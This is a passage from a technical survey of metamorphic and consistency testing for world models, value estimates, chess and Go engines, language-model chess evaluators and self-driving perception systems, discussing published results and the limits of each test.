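The score cannot reveal this because it only compares generated frames with each other, and they match whether the camera retraced its path or hardly moved. The error also depends on the scenery. Two views of a blank wall from half a metre apart have nearly identical pixels, while a shift of a few pixels in front of a bookcase produces a large error, so a model that generates blurred or plain scenes has an advantage. Matrix-Game 2.0 did score lower on image quality (0.5180 against 0.5655), which fits this explanation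 without proving it. The published score is an average over all the paths, so the contribution of the left-and-right path is also unclear. That path may even have made the average worse, since the camera ended up far to the right.

Matrix-Game 2.0 does respond, at least partly, to commands. Ye and colleagues also recovered camera paths from the videos and compared them with the commanded motion. Matrix-Game 2.0 had a lower position error than MIND-World (0.0265 against 0.0356) but a higher rotation error (0.6914 against 0.4395). But they rescaled each path to fit before measuring the error, so moving only a tenth as far as commanded, in the right directions, would not increase a model's position error. The pixel score also does not penalise a model for moving too little.

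Other parts of the benchmark use footage recorded in the game engine Unreal Engine 5 as the correct answer. On the main such test, which covers long videos, MIND-World had the lower error, 0.1091 against 0.1188. However, MIND-World had trained on footage from the same benchmark, which makes the comparison a little unfair.

In third-person view, the pixel score reverses the ranking and favors MIND-World, at 0.0327 against 0.0372 for Matrix-Game 2.0 (lower is better). Human viewers agreed with that ranking, because Matrix-Game 2.0 could not control a visible character, so the score is somewhat informative. A tester could make it much more useful by also requiring the camera to have moved in the commanded direction by the turning point. On the left-and-right path, MIND-World would pass this check and Matrix-Game 2.0 would fail it.

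### One set of physics for every action

He and colleagues measured the shared-world gap in three simulated tasks: pushing a cube, pushing a rope and pouring water. For each starting state, the model predicted the results of three different actions. A vision network trained on simulator frames read the objects' positions from the generated videos. The researchers had nine candidate combinations of physical properties to try in the simulator for the cube (drag and elasticity), nine for the rope and sixteen for the water.

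OneWorld is built on ACWM-DiT, a video model that predicts the result of each action separately. Further training made these predictions compatible with one another, using a network already trained to detect whether several outcomes came from the same physical world. The same network also guides OneWorld while it generates video. In the table, the separate-fit error is the E_ind defined earlier, and the gap is E_shared − E_ind.

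| Task | ACWM-DiT: separate-fit error | ACWM-DiT: gap | OneWorld: separate-fit error | OneWorld: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push cube | 0.0754 | 0.0225 | 0.0738 | 0.0036 |
| Push rope | 0.0413 | 0.0139 | 0.0401 | 0.0021 |
| Pour water | 0.0904 | 0.0350 | 0.0885 | 0.0056 |

The average gap fell by 84.3%, while ordinary prediction error on the moving parts of the video fell by only about 3% over the same three tasks. Judged by prediction error alone, the two models would have seemed nearly equal, so this is good evidence that the relation measures something ordinary accuracy tests barely detect.

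The separate-fit error hardly changed, though, and it is much larger than the gap. Even when each action is allowed its own physical properties, the predicted motion does not match the simulator very well. Some of that error may come from the vision network, but the training improved the agreement between predictions much more than their individual accuracy.

He and colleagues knew the true properties of each simulated world, so they could also check whether the properties that best fitted all three predictions together were the true ones. They were in 57.3% of cases for ACWM-DiT and 85.0% for OneWorld. On physical properties halfway between those used in training, OneWorld's gap was somewhat larger but still far below ACWM-DiT's (0.0046 against 0.0243 for the cube).

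He and colleagues also tried to make the predictions consistent by using the same random noise for each action, so that any difference between the videos would come from the actions. The gap instead grew in all three tasks, from 0.0225 to 0.0305 for the cube. Anyone who plans to run such tests therefore can't rely on shared noise to make the videos for different actions show the same world.

Measuring the gap requires a simulator that can replay the actions from the same starting state, but no recorded outcome. A tester with such a simulator could also compare the predictions directly with the true outcomes. The gap then helps to diagnose the error by distinguishing contradictory physics from physics that is consistently wrong.

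### What a matched simulator run can add

For *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built nine scenes in the Unity game engine, ran the same actions in Unity and in world models, and compared the results directly. They tested six models, usually with five generations per setting, though not every test could be run on every model. Most of these are ordinary tests against a correct answer, and they give some idea of what relations alone would miss.

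In one scene, a ball rolls into a support, the support topples, and a row of dominoes falls. Google's Project Genie, an earlier system than Genie 4, reproduced the whole chain in only 3 of 15 runs. A vision-language model judged the videos by answering questions about each stage. It passed 13 of 15 runs of Unity's own footage, so the judge's mistakes cannot explain most of the difference. Project Genie did far better on isolated questions about cause and effect, with 90% correct against 100% for Unity. Its three successes all came when the ball hit the support squarely, and it failed all ten runs in which the ball only clipped the support or went straight to the dominoes.

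In a driving scene, Matrix-Game 2.0 moved the camera along the road and left the car parked. The car's final position was wrong by 29.65 metres, the same error a car that never moves would have. If a tester tracked only the car, this video would satisfy the identity and inverse relations perfectly.

In a billiards scene, a test that compared only endpoints would have missed most of the error in Matrix-Game 2.0's videos. The ball finished only 0.45 metres from the correct place, but its momentum and kinetic energy were off by 23% on average. The same measurement on Unity's own video gave an error of 4.9%.

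One of Hu and colleagues' checks tests a single run without a reference run. If a single sun lights a scene, all shadows must imply the same light direction. For objects on and around a dining table, they estimated a light direction from each object's shadow and measured how far the directions disagreed within each frame. The average disagreement ranged from 59 degrees for Matrix-Game 3.0 to 98 degrees for Waypoint-1.5. But Waypoint-1.5 also had the steadiest shadow shapes and the least jitter in shadow direction, so a test of smoothness over time would have ranked it near the top.

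These numbers are large enough to raise doubts about the measurement. Hu and colleagues used the circular standard deviation, a measure of spread for angles, which would usually be around 70 degrees for four shadows pointing in completely random directions. So either the models draw each shadow almost independently of the others, or the program that finds the shadows, which looks for dark areas around each object, cannot reliably measure their direction. Running the same program on Unity's own renders, where one sun lights everything, can separate the two explanations. The shadow result counts against the models only if the disagreement in those renders is much smaller.

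### Models that predict latent states

A pose estimator cannot be used on a model that never produces an image. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, studied one such model, TD-MPC2, on a simulated pendulum to find out whether it had learned how a pendulum moves or had only memorised examples. They trained 35 copies, using five random seeds for each of seven combinations of settings. To compare latent states with the true pendulum, they fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from the latent vector to the observation.

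Their first test compares the model's rollouts with the simulator. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting that the pendulum stays still. The baseline is a memoriser that finds the nearest recorded state and repeats what came next. At ten steps, the model scored 0.58 with the standard settings and the memoriser scored 0.28. The model did significantly better than the memoriser with six of the seven combinations of settings at ten steps, but with only two at five steps, partly because the memoriser also does well over short stretches. By 25 steps, the model's score with the standard settings was −0.01, about the same as predicting no movement.

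For comparison, Francisco and colleagues also scored simulators with deliberately wrong physical constants. The most distorted set, in which the gravity coefficient could be off by a factor of up to 2.7, scored 0.59 at ten steps, about the same as the trained model. They warn against concluding that these simulators and the trained model are wrong in similar ways.

The second test is closer to a metamorphic one. They ran the model from one latent state, altered part of that state, ran it again, and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change in the simulator's output. A model that predicted no change at all would have an error of 1. The standard model's error was 1.00 at five steps, 1.61 at ten and 2.09 at 25. At ten and 25 steps, the average error was above 1 for every combination of settings.

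At ten steps, the model predicts the pendulum's path much better than a memoriser, but its predicted response to a change in the state is less accurate than predicting no response. This matters for planning, which depends on the differences between predicted outcomes. However, the altered states involved speeds outside the normal range of the training data, the edited vector may not correspond to any state the encoder would produce, and a linear map may misread what the model represents. Any of these could raise the error even if the model's dynamics are accurate near familiar states.

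Both tests needed the true simulator, but the training experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a tester could sometimes work without it. When they penalised differences between latent states, the errors measured from the decoded video fell. So latent distances must carry some information about violations of identity, inverse and composition, at least in those models.

### Routes and text

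Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied the same idea to sequences of symbols in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained language-model-style networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Two lists of turns that lead to the same junction, with the same destination, must allow the same continuations, so the researchers tested whether the model accepts the same ones after both. They also tested whether, when two lists lead to different junctions, the model accepts some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. This second test catches a model that treats every place alike.

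The networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn, but those trained on efficient routes often failed both tests. They also performed poorly when a detour forced them off the expected route. Vafa and colleagues needed the street map to know which lists of turns led to the same junction, so the test required a correct model of the city even though it compared the network's outputs with each other. Wang and colleagues' composition test is a continuous version of the first test, but it needs only ordinary geometry to determine which displacements lead to the same place.

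Text simulators such as Qwen-AgentWorld allow a similar test. A tester can create folders A and B in one order and then, in a separate run, in the other, asking each time for an alphabetical list of folders. The predicted output should be the same in both runs, apart from details such as creation times. Creating a folder and then deleting it should also leave the list unchanged. Creating a folder with a different name, however, must change the list. A simulator that always returns the same text would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

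These checks don't need a pose estimator or vision network because the tester can compare names exactly. For harmless commands, the tester can also easily find the true output by running them in a disposable copy of a real computer.

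## Which relations must a value estimate satisfy, and do learned ones satisfy them?

Value estimates are harder to check than predicted states. A tester can see within a second whether a robot's arm moved as predicted, but the value of a state is an average over possible futures that may last thousands of steps. The tester can instead check how values relate to each other, though several of the obvious relations hold only for some kinds of value.

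### The value of a policy and the optimal value

As a formula, the value of state s under the policy π is the expectation

V(s, π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The optimal value, V⋆(s), is the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. A tester needs to know whether a network estimates the optimal value or the value of a particular policy, because even an exact estimate of a suboptimal policy's value can break relations that hold for the optimal value.

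Take symmetry. Let g be a mirror reflection under which the dynamics are equivariant, and suppose that mirroring a state and an action leaves the reward unchanged. Every policy π then has a mirror image, gπ, which takes the mirrored action in each mirrored state. An agent that starts in gs and follows gπ goes through the mirrored version of each possible future, with the same probability and the same rewards, so

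V(gs, gπ) = V(s, π).

Because every policy has a mirror image, the best achievable value must also be the same from both states:

V⋆(gs) = V⋆(s).

For a fixed policy π, V(gs, π) = V(s, π) is guaranteed only if π takes mirrored actions in mirrored states. A cleaning robot that turns right whenever it meets a wall doesn't meet this condition. If its charger is round the corner to the right, it arrives quickly. In the mirrored room the charger is on the left, and the robot may take minutes to find it. Correct value estimates for this policy differ between the two rooms, so a tester who expected them to be equal would get a false alarm. The reward must also be symmetrical, so the equality isn't guaranteed for a robot that earns its reward only at the left-hand door.

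### Exchanging the players

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, let the value be 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. Let c be the operation that swaps the colours of all the pieces, flips the board so that the pawns still advance the right way, and gives the move to the other player. Then

V⋆(cs) = −V⋆(s).

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The relation holds in a finished game because the swap turns a win for White into a win for Black. Now suppose that it holds for every position one move after s. If White is to move in s, White chooses the move that leads to the highest value. In cs, Black has the corresponding moves, each leading to the same value with the opposite sign, and chooses the lowest, which is minus the highest value available in s. The relation therefore holds for s.

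If the value estimate assumes fixed policies, the players must exchange policies as well as colors. If a grandmaster always plays White and a beginner always plays Black, a level position is good for White both before and after the swap. The tester also has to know which player's point of view the program uses. Some chess programs report every score from the point of view of the player to move, so the swap should leave their scores unchanged.

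### Distances to a goal

Many agents estimate how many steps they need to reach a goal. Write d(a, c) for the smallest expected number of steps from state a to state c. One way to get from a to c is to go through b, so

d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c).

Estimates of the fewest steps between places must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the estimate from one place to another can't be more than the total by way of a third. Suppose a network estimates 4 steps from the door to the table, 5 from the table to the window and 12 from the door to the window. Going by way of the table would take 9, so at least one of the estimates is wrong.

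The triangle inequality also applies to values. If every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the optimal value is minus the distance, so the inequality changes direction. If the agent receives a reward of 1 only on arrival, discounted by γ for each step, the optimal value in a deterministic world is γᵈ, where d is the distance. The optimal value of going from a to c must then be at least the product of the optimal values of going from a to b and from b to c.

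The intermediate point has to be a complete state. If b means "anywhere in the kitchen", a robot might be 3 steps from the kitchen's near door, and the far door might be 2 steps from the garden. The robot is more than 5 steps from the garden, because it still has to cross the kitchen.

The triangle inequality can also fail for a fixed policy. A robot might take 4 steps from the door to the table and 5 from the table to the window, but wander for 30 when its goal is to go from the door to the window. Estimates that violate the inequality could therefore be accurate estimates of a bad policy. Distances also need not be equal in both directions, since pushing a glass off a table is much quicker than putting it back.

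### Changing the reward

Suppose the tester multiplies every reward by α and adds β. In a task that never ends, the extra β at each step contributes β + γβ + γ²β + …, which adds up to β/(1 − γ). The new value is therefore

V′(s, π) = αV(s, π) + β/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, doubling each reward and then adding 1 turns a value of 10 into 30. The optimal value follows the same formula if the multiplier α is positive, because the policies keep the same ranking. If α is negative, the ranking reverses, and the formula holds only for the value of a fixed policy.

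Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy if the task can end. Suppose an agent can leave a maze for a reward of 5, which ends the task, or stay inside forever and earn 0 at each step. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward makes leaving worth 6 and staying worth 10, so the agent should now stay.

Most value networks take only the state as input, and rewards affect them only during training, so a tester can't apply this relation to a trained network. The tester would have to train another network with the altered rewards and compare the two, which tests the training program. Even then, two networks trained on the same rewards from different random starts would give somewhat different values, and a learning rate that suits small rewards may fail with large ones.

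If the network takes the reward or the goal as an input, the tester can change that input and test the trained network directly. The triangle inequality also needs a goal input, because testing it requires changing the goal. Symmetry and player exchange change only the state, so they work on any value network for a suitable task.

### The Bellman equation as a relation

A network that returned 0 for every state would satisfy symmetry, sign reversal and the triangle inequality. The Bellman equation is stricter because it includes the actual reward. For a fixed policy,

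V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows s. It relates two successive estimates, so s is the source input and s′ is the follow-up input, except that the environment produces the follow-up instead of the tester. Researchers call the difference between the two sides the Bellman residual, or Bellman error.

For the optimal value, the right-hand side uses the best available action instead of the policy's action. Mixing up the two versions causes false alarms. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two actions that earn nothing immediately and lead to states worth 10 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the correct value for this policy is 4.5. The optimal version of the equation would require 9, so this correct estimate would have a residual of magnitude 4.5.

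If the tester can check every state, a small residual guarantees a small error. Let e(s) be the estimate minus the true value. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so subtracting it gives

residual(s) = e(s) − γE[e(s′)].

Let R be the size of the largest residual and M the size of the largest error. Every error is then at most R + γM, including the largest one. So M ≤ R + γM, which rearranges to

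M ≤ R/(1 − γ).

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) also gives a lower limit on the largest error, R/(1 + γ), where R is the largest residual. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the largest error is between about 0.5 and 100.

The range is this wide because errors in successive states can cancel. An estimate that is 100 too high everywhere has a residual of 100 − 99 = 1. An estimate that is off by 1 in a random direction at each state also has residuals with an average size of about 1. A tester who compared only the residuals would rate the two estimates as equally good.

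### What happens when some steps are missing

The guarantee disappears if the data are incomplete. Suppose the recordings contain a single step, from state A to state B, with a reward of 0. No later reward exists either, so both states have a true value of 0. With γ = 0.99, a network that estimates 99 for A and 100 for B has a residual of

99 − (0 + 0.99 × 100) = 0.

The network passes even though its estimates are off by 99 and 100. The data don't constrain the estimate for B, so the error in the estimate for A can be arbitrarily large. If B led back to itself and the recordings included that step, the residual there would be 100 − 99 = 1, and the bound would correctly allow an error of up to 100.

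Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the policy would reach a situation missing from the data, and they show that it also happens in practice. They trained networks to estimate the values of expert policies for five simulated robots. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, adjusts the network to make the residuals as small as possible. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly trains the network towards targets computed from an older copy of itself. The researchers could compute the residuals exactly because the simulators and policies were deterministic. They estimated the true values by running the policies.

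These are the results for the humanoid robot. The residuals are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value. The noise level is the probability that the robot collecting the data took a random action, and it also sets the amount of noise added to its other actions.

| Data | Residual minimisation: residual | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: residual | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
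|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the expert policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, the network with the far smaller residual had about six times the value error of the other network. From top to bottom of the residual-minimisation columns, the residual shrinks while the value error grows roughly tenfold.

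Residuals correlated strongly with value errors when the data came from the policy under evaluation and the researchers compared only networks trained by the same method. This makes residuals reasonable for tracking a single training run, but a planner's value network often has to estimate the value of actions that are not in the recorded data.

### Can better estimates of the residual help?

Randomness also makes the Bellman equation harder to test. Suppose a task ends with a payment of 0 or 10, each equally likely. The correct value beforehand is 5, but every recorded ending differs from it by 5, so even a perfect estimate has a mean squared residual of 25. Its true residual is 0, because the Bellman equation concerns the average outcome. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the double-sampling problem and states that the residual cannot be estimated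 from such data without further assumptions. If a simulator can return to the same state, the tester can repeat the step many times and average the outcomes.

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, argue that researchers gave up on residuals too early, partly because of this noise. They train a separate network to predict the average of the right-hand side, then compare its predictions with the value estimates on held-out recordings. The method chose good policies in a range of tasks, including Atari games, while some competing methods did no better than chance in some tasks.

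The guarantee requires the data to cover every combination of state and action. If each combination makes up at least a fraction ψ of the data, and the residual is known exactly, the root-mean-square error is at most the root-mean-square residual divided by (1 − γ)√ψ. With 10,000 equally common combinations and γ = 0.99, a residual of 1 would allow an error of up to 10,000. The guarantee is therefore very loose, though the method can work well in practice.

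These results don't contradict those of Fujimoto and colleagues, whose deterministic simulators had no noise to remove. The failures there came from missing steps, which a better average cannot supply. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) also finds that selection by residual generally needs stricter conditions than estimating a policy's total reward, although it is easier to tune. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls the residual a poor proxy for accuracy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) shows that two standard interpretations of the single-step error can give increasingly different numbers as networks become more nonlinear.

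If the agent has a world model, the tester can use it to predict the next state and reward after an unrecorded action, and compute the residual from those predictions. This tests whether the agent's parts agree with each other. A large residual shows that the value network, the dynamics network or the reward network is wrong, but doesn't identify which. A small residual may mean only that the value network has learned the correct values for an incorrect model.

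### Leela Chess Zero

Chess is well suited to testing value relations because the rules make some of them exact, while nobody knows the true value of most positions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

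They checked four relations, allowing for the change of viewpoint after each move:

- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the value.
- Recommended moves: playing the move that Leela considers best should hardly change the value.
- Board transformations: with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the value.
- Position mirroring: exchanging the two players' positions should not change the value for the player to move.

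The relations for forced and recommended moves are versions of the Bellman equation for a game with no reward until the end. If a recommended move is a blunder, the correct value changes, so a violation can come from a bad move as well as a bad estimate. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

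For most of the relations, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. For board transformations they generated 200,000 artificial positions. This is how often the scores differed by more than each threshold when Leela's search examined 400 positions, or nodes, which is enough for superhuman play:

| Relation | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
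| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large violations are rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). A gap of 0.5 means that at least one score is off by 0.25 or more. Leela ran in an almost deterministic setup, so chance does not explain the gaps.

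The rates for different relations are not directly comparable. For board transformations, Fluri and colleagues took the largest difference across seven altered boards, which gives each position more chances to fail. The rate for mirroring is probably low because Leela's network receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a position and its mirrored version produce nearly identical inputs.

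More search reduced the violations. For recommended moves, 11.2% of gaps exceeded 0.25 with a single node, 0.2% with 400 nodes and 0.03% with 3,200. The single-node figure comes closest to testing the learned estimate alone, so the network is much less consistent than the complete program. This matters for agents that use a value network with little or no search.

Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly selected the artificial boards with the largest gaps, then combined and altered them. With 1,600 nodes, random sampling found gaps above 0.25 in 0.4% of boards, while three runs of the algorithm found them in 0.9% to 1.2%. For gaps above 0.75, the rates were 0.01% for random sampling and 0.08% to 0.2% for the algorithm. However, the algorithm found fewer gaps above 0.05 (about 9% against 15%). It is useful for finding serious failures, but its rates don't measure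 how often they occur in normal play.

### Stockfish, and the effect of unusual positions

Results for Stockfish, another superhuman program, at first looked much worse. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) tested it on more than 40,000 positions and found appreciable deviations from every relation. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced these results and then changed the conditions. In the original tests, Stockfish searched only 10 half-moves deep (five moves by each player), and many of the positions were random or came from chess problems.

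With the original settings, 10.48% of positions violated the mirror relation even at the most generous tolerance, which ignored gaps of up to 100 centipawns, the value of one pawn. Searching the same positions to depth 20 instead of 10 raised the mirror relation's violation rate by an average of 6.9% across the tolerances. Using only positions from real games, still at depth 10, reduced the rate at the most generous tolerance to about 1%.

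Changing both removed most of the violations. Martin and colleagues took 21,000 positions from games on the chess site Lichess and searched them to depth 20. The violation rate for a reflected board averaged 3.4% across the tolerances, and was close to zero when they ignored gaps of up to 30 centipawns. They also ran much longer searches on 200 realistic positions from the original set, and for each one found a depth beyond which the violations stopped.

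Before that point, a violation can appear at one search depth and disappear at the next. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, the mirror relation held at depths 19 and 21 but failed at depth 20. At that depth, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns in the original position and Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns in the mirrored one.

Martin and colleagues traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, and Stockfish skips branches that look irrelevant given what it has already found, so it searches different lines in a position and its mirror image. When they changed the code to make the orders match, 95.4% of the differences on random positions and 64.45% of those on Lichess positions disappeared at depth 10. At depth 20, only 10.0% and 4.94% disappeared, although about half of the differences fell below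 0.4 pawns. Move order therefore explains most of the differences at depth 10 but only part of them at depth 20.

They conclude that the behaviour is a feature of the search and not a bug. This is fair as a judgment of the code, since forcing the order to match would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. But the two positions have equivalent true values, so at least one of the shallow scores is wrong. That error matters to an agent that acts on the shallow score, even though the code doesn't need fixing.

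This criticism applies less to the Leela results than to the original Stockfish results, because three of Leela's four relations used positions from real games and violations still appeared with 3,200 nodes. However, both studies found that more search removed most violations on realistic positions. The remaining large ones were rare for Leela, and Martin and colleagues found none for Stockfish at great depth. The studies give good evidence that these relations can reveal errors in quick value estimates, but much weaker evidence that they can reveal serious faults in a strong program given time to search. A tester with a chess program can also search the violating positions more deeply to find out which score was wrong, but this check isn't available for an agent with only a value network.

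One of the relations for Stockfish is not quite true. It requires that replacing a piece with a better one, such as a rook with a queen, never makes a position worse. But a queen can stalemate the opponent where a rook would not, which turns a win into a draw. Violations of this relation were very rare in any case.

### Meaningless stones in Go

The rules of Go are less useful for predicting how adding a single stone should change a value estimate, because the stone may or may not matter. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two stones that should have no effect on the result. To check this, they required a strong version of the program KataGo, using 800 simulated continuations per position, to give nearly the same chance of winning with and without the added stones.

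They then took 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself and looked for altered positions where a weaker version's estimate was wrong by at least 50 percentage points, although it had been roughly right on the original. Without search, KataGo's network made such an error in every game. With 25 simulations it did so in 89% of games, and with 50 in 58%.

These are the shares of games with at least one failure, and an average game offered about 600,000 altered positions. The test also depends on the stronger program, which uses a similar network and could misjudge the same positions. As a check, three amateur players looked at 100 examples from across the experiments and quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them.

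Lan and colleagues examined cases in which the added stones changed KataGo's chosen move and found that the program often relied too heavily on which move came last. This suggests a relation that can be tested without a stronger program. If two orders of play lead to the same position, with the same player to move and the same moves legal from then on, the optimal value should be the same.

### Language models as chess evaluators

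Language models can also estimate the value of a chess position from text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao et al., 2025) tested six models from late 2025, five of which answered without reasoning first. For each relation, it used 500 pairs of positions and counted a pair as consistent if the scores agreed to within 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight or bishop.

All six models failed when the researchers rotated positions without pawns by 180 degrees. The best had only 10.6% consistent pairs. The average gap between scores hid most of these failures, because it left out refusals, failed calls and scores that claimed a forced checkmate:

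| Model | Average gap in centipawns | Pairs included in the average | Consistent pairs out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 366 | 14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 104 | 53 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 32 | 8 |

DeepSeek Chat had the fewest consistent pairs of these three models, even though it had the smallest average gap. That average covers only 32 of the 500 pairs. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average gap. Most of its failures were ordinary scores that disagreed, so they counted towards its average.

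Many of the failures occurred before the models evaluated the position. The six models called a rotated position illegal in 1,324 answers, and in 818 of those they said that one side had more than one king. Every position had exactly one king of each colour, so the models had misread the text. The researchers had made the positions by playing random moves and removing the pawns, so the positions were odd. That oddness alone does not explain the failures, because the models declined to score only 355 of the original positions, compared with 1,367 after rotation.

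The models did better on three other relations: left-right reflection, exchanging the players, and describing the same position in words instead of chess notation. Depending on the model, 13.0% to 40.9% of the pairs with two ordinary scores were still inconsistent. Hu and colleagues also measured accuracy by comparing the models' scores with Stockfish's. With rotation left out, the models ranked in the same order by consistency as by accuracy, except that the top two swapped places. This is some evidence that models with more violations also make more errors, but it comes from only six models. It also compares the models overall, so it does not show that a given model's violations occur on the positions it gets wrong.

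## What do tests of self-driving systems show about altered inputs?

A tester can rotate a chess position exactly, because it is only a list of pieces and squares. Adding rain to a photograph of a road is much less exact, and so is the assumption that the rain should not affect the steering. Researchers have altered the inputs of driving systems for nearly a decade, so their tests provide good evidence of how often an apparent failure comes from the alteration instead of the system.

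### DeepTest

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built a tool called DeepTest and used it to test three neural networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed well in a public self-driving competition. The networks compute a steering angle from camera images. DeepTest alters a recorded image by changing its brightness or contrast, by shifting, enlarging, slanting, rotating or blurring it, or by adding fog or rain. The metamorphic relation is that the steering angle should stay the same after any of these changes.

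Requiring identical angles would cause many false alarms, because a car can usually steer slightly differently and still be safe. The tool therefore uses a looser rule. Let θₜ be the network's angle for the altered image and θ̂ the human label for the original image. The rule requires

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ sets the tolerance.

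This test is only partly metamorphic, because it needs a human label for every source image. It also counts a violation when the network was already badly wrong on the original image and adding rain did not change its output.

The rule allows larger steering errors than it appears to. The networks express steering on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means 25 degrees. Chauffeur's MSE is 0.06, so at λ = 5 its angle can differ from the label by about 14 degrees. Epoch is less accurate, with an MSE of 0.10, so its angle can differ by nearly 18 degrees.

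For every change except fog, rain and combinations, Tian and colleagues ignored any setting, such as a rotation of 30 degrees, that shifted the network's average error by more than a threshold ε. This filter removes changes large enough to alter the correct steering angle. However, it can hide the worst faults, because a network that failed on nearly every brightened image would have a much higher average error too.

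These are the violations across all three networks:

| λ | Simple changes, ε = 0.01 | Simple changes, ε = 0.03 | Simple changes, ε = 0.05 | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,666 | 23,391 | 29,649 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 3 | 1,396 | 2,414 | 3,376 | 5,452 | 1,483 |
| 5 | 95 | 330 | 641 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 2,801 | 63 |

For the simple changes, the number of violations depends mostly on the tolerance, λ. Raising λ from 1 to 5 removes almost 99% of the violations at ε = 0.03. The same increase removes only half of the fog violations, which means many of those errors are large. Rambo alone accounts for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog violations at λ = 5.

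At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, there were 6,339 violations, including 820 from a search that combined several changes on one image. Tian and colleagues checked them by hand and judged 130, or 2%, to be false alarms. The rate was 8% for the simple changes and under 1% for fog. They reported this check for only one setting, so the false-alarm rate at λ = 1 is unknown. It is probably higher, since a steering angle 14 degrees from the human label is much more likely to be unsafe than one 6 degrees away. They were also judging their own tool, and they call the check subjective and approximate.

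Tian and colleagues fixed some of the weaknesses by retraining Epoch with foggy and rainy images. Its error on other foggy images then fell from 0.18 to 0.10, the same as its original error in clear weather.

### Apollo's missing obstacles

The relation is on firmer ground when it follows from the system's own specification. In 2018, two researchers tested the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that finds obstacles with a laser scanner. Each frame from the scanner is a cloud of more than 100,000 points. Apollo discards the points outside the drivable area, which it knows from a map, and looks for cars, pedestrians and cyclists among the rest. Extra points outside the drivable area should therefore not remove any obstacle inside it. If O is the set of obstacles found in the original frame and O′ the set found after adding the points, then

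O ⊆ O′.

The researchers drew 1,000 frames at random from Baidu's published recordings, scattered extra points outside the drivable area, and ran the software on both versions. They did this three times, with different numbers of points:

| Points added | Frames that lost obstacles, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 335 |

Adding ten points to one frame made the system miss a pedestrian, and adding 1,000 points to another made it miss three cars. Baidu's team confirmed the error and suggested training the network on altered data.

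The true violation rates may be higher, because the researchers compared only the number of obstacles. If the software missed a real car in the altered frame but detected one that wasn't there, the frame would still pass. Some of the lost obstacles may have been false detections to begin with, but even then the software must have been wrong about one of the two frames.

The extra points represent dust, insects or sensor noise. But a real speck would also block the laser beam behind it, and 1,000 specks at random heights may be rare, so the result for ten points is the most convincing, although its violation rate is the lowest. *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with Apollo's cameras. Obstacle detection was inconsistent when the researchers changed the brightness of parts of a scene.

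### Relations from traffic rules

Image editors have improved a lot since DeepTest, and language models can now propose relations. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMT*, combined the two:

1. Language models turned 110 traffic rules from Germany and California into relations. One of them requires a car approaching an intersection to slow down if the tester adds a red light.
2. For each short recorded clip, a vision-language model described the scene, and a language model picked a relation to suit it.
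3. An image editor added the red light, or whatever else the relation called for.
4. VISTA, a world model trained on driving footage, generated the follow-up video from the edited image.

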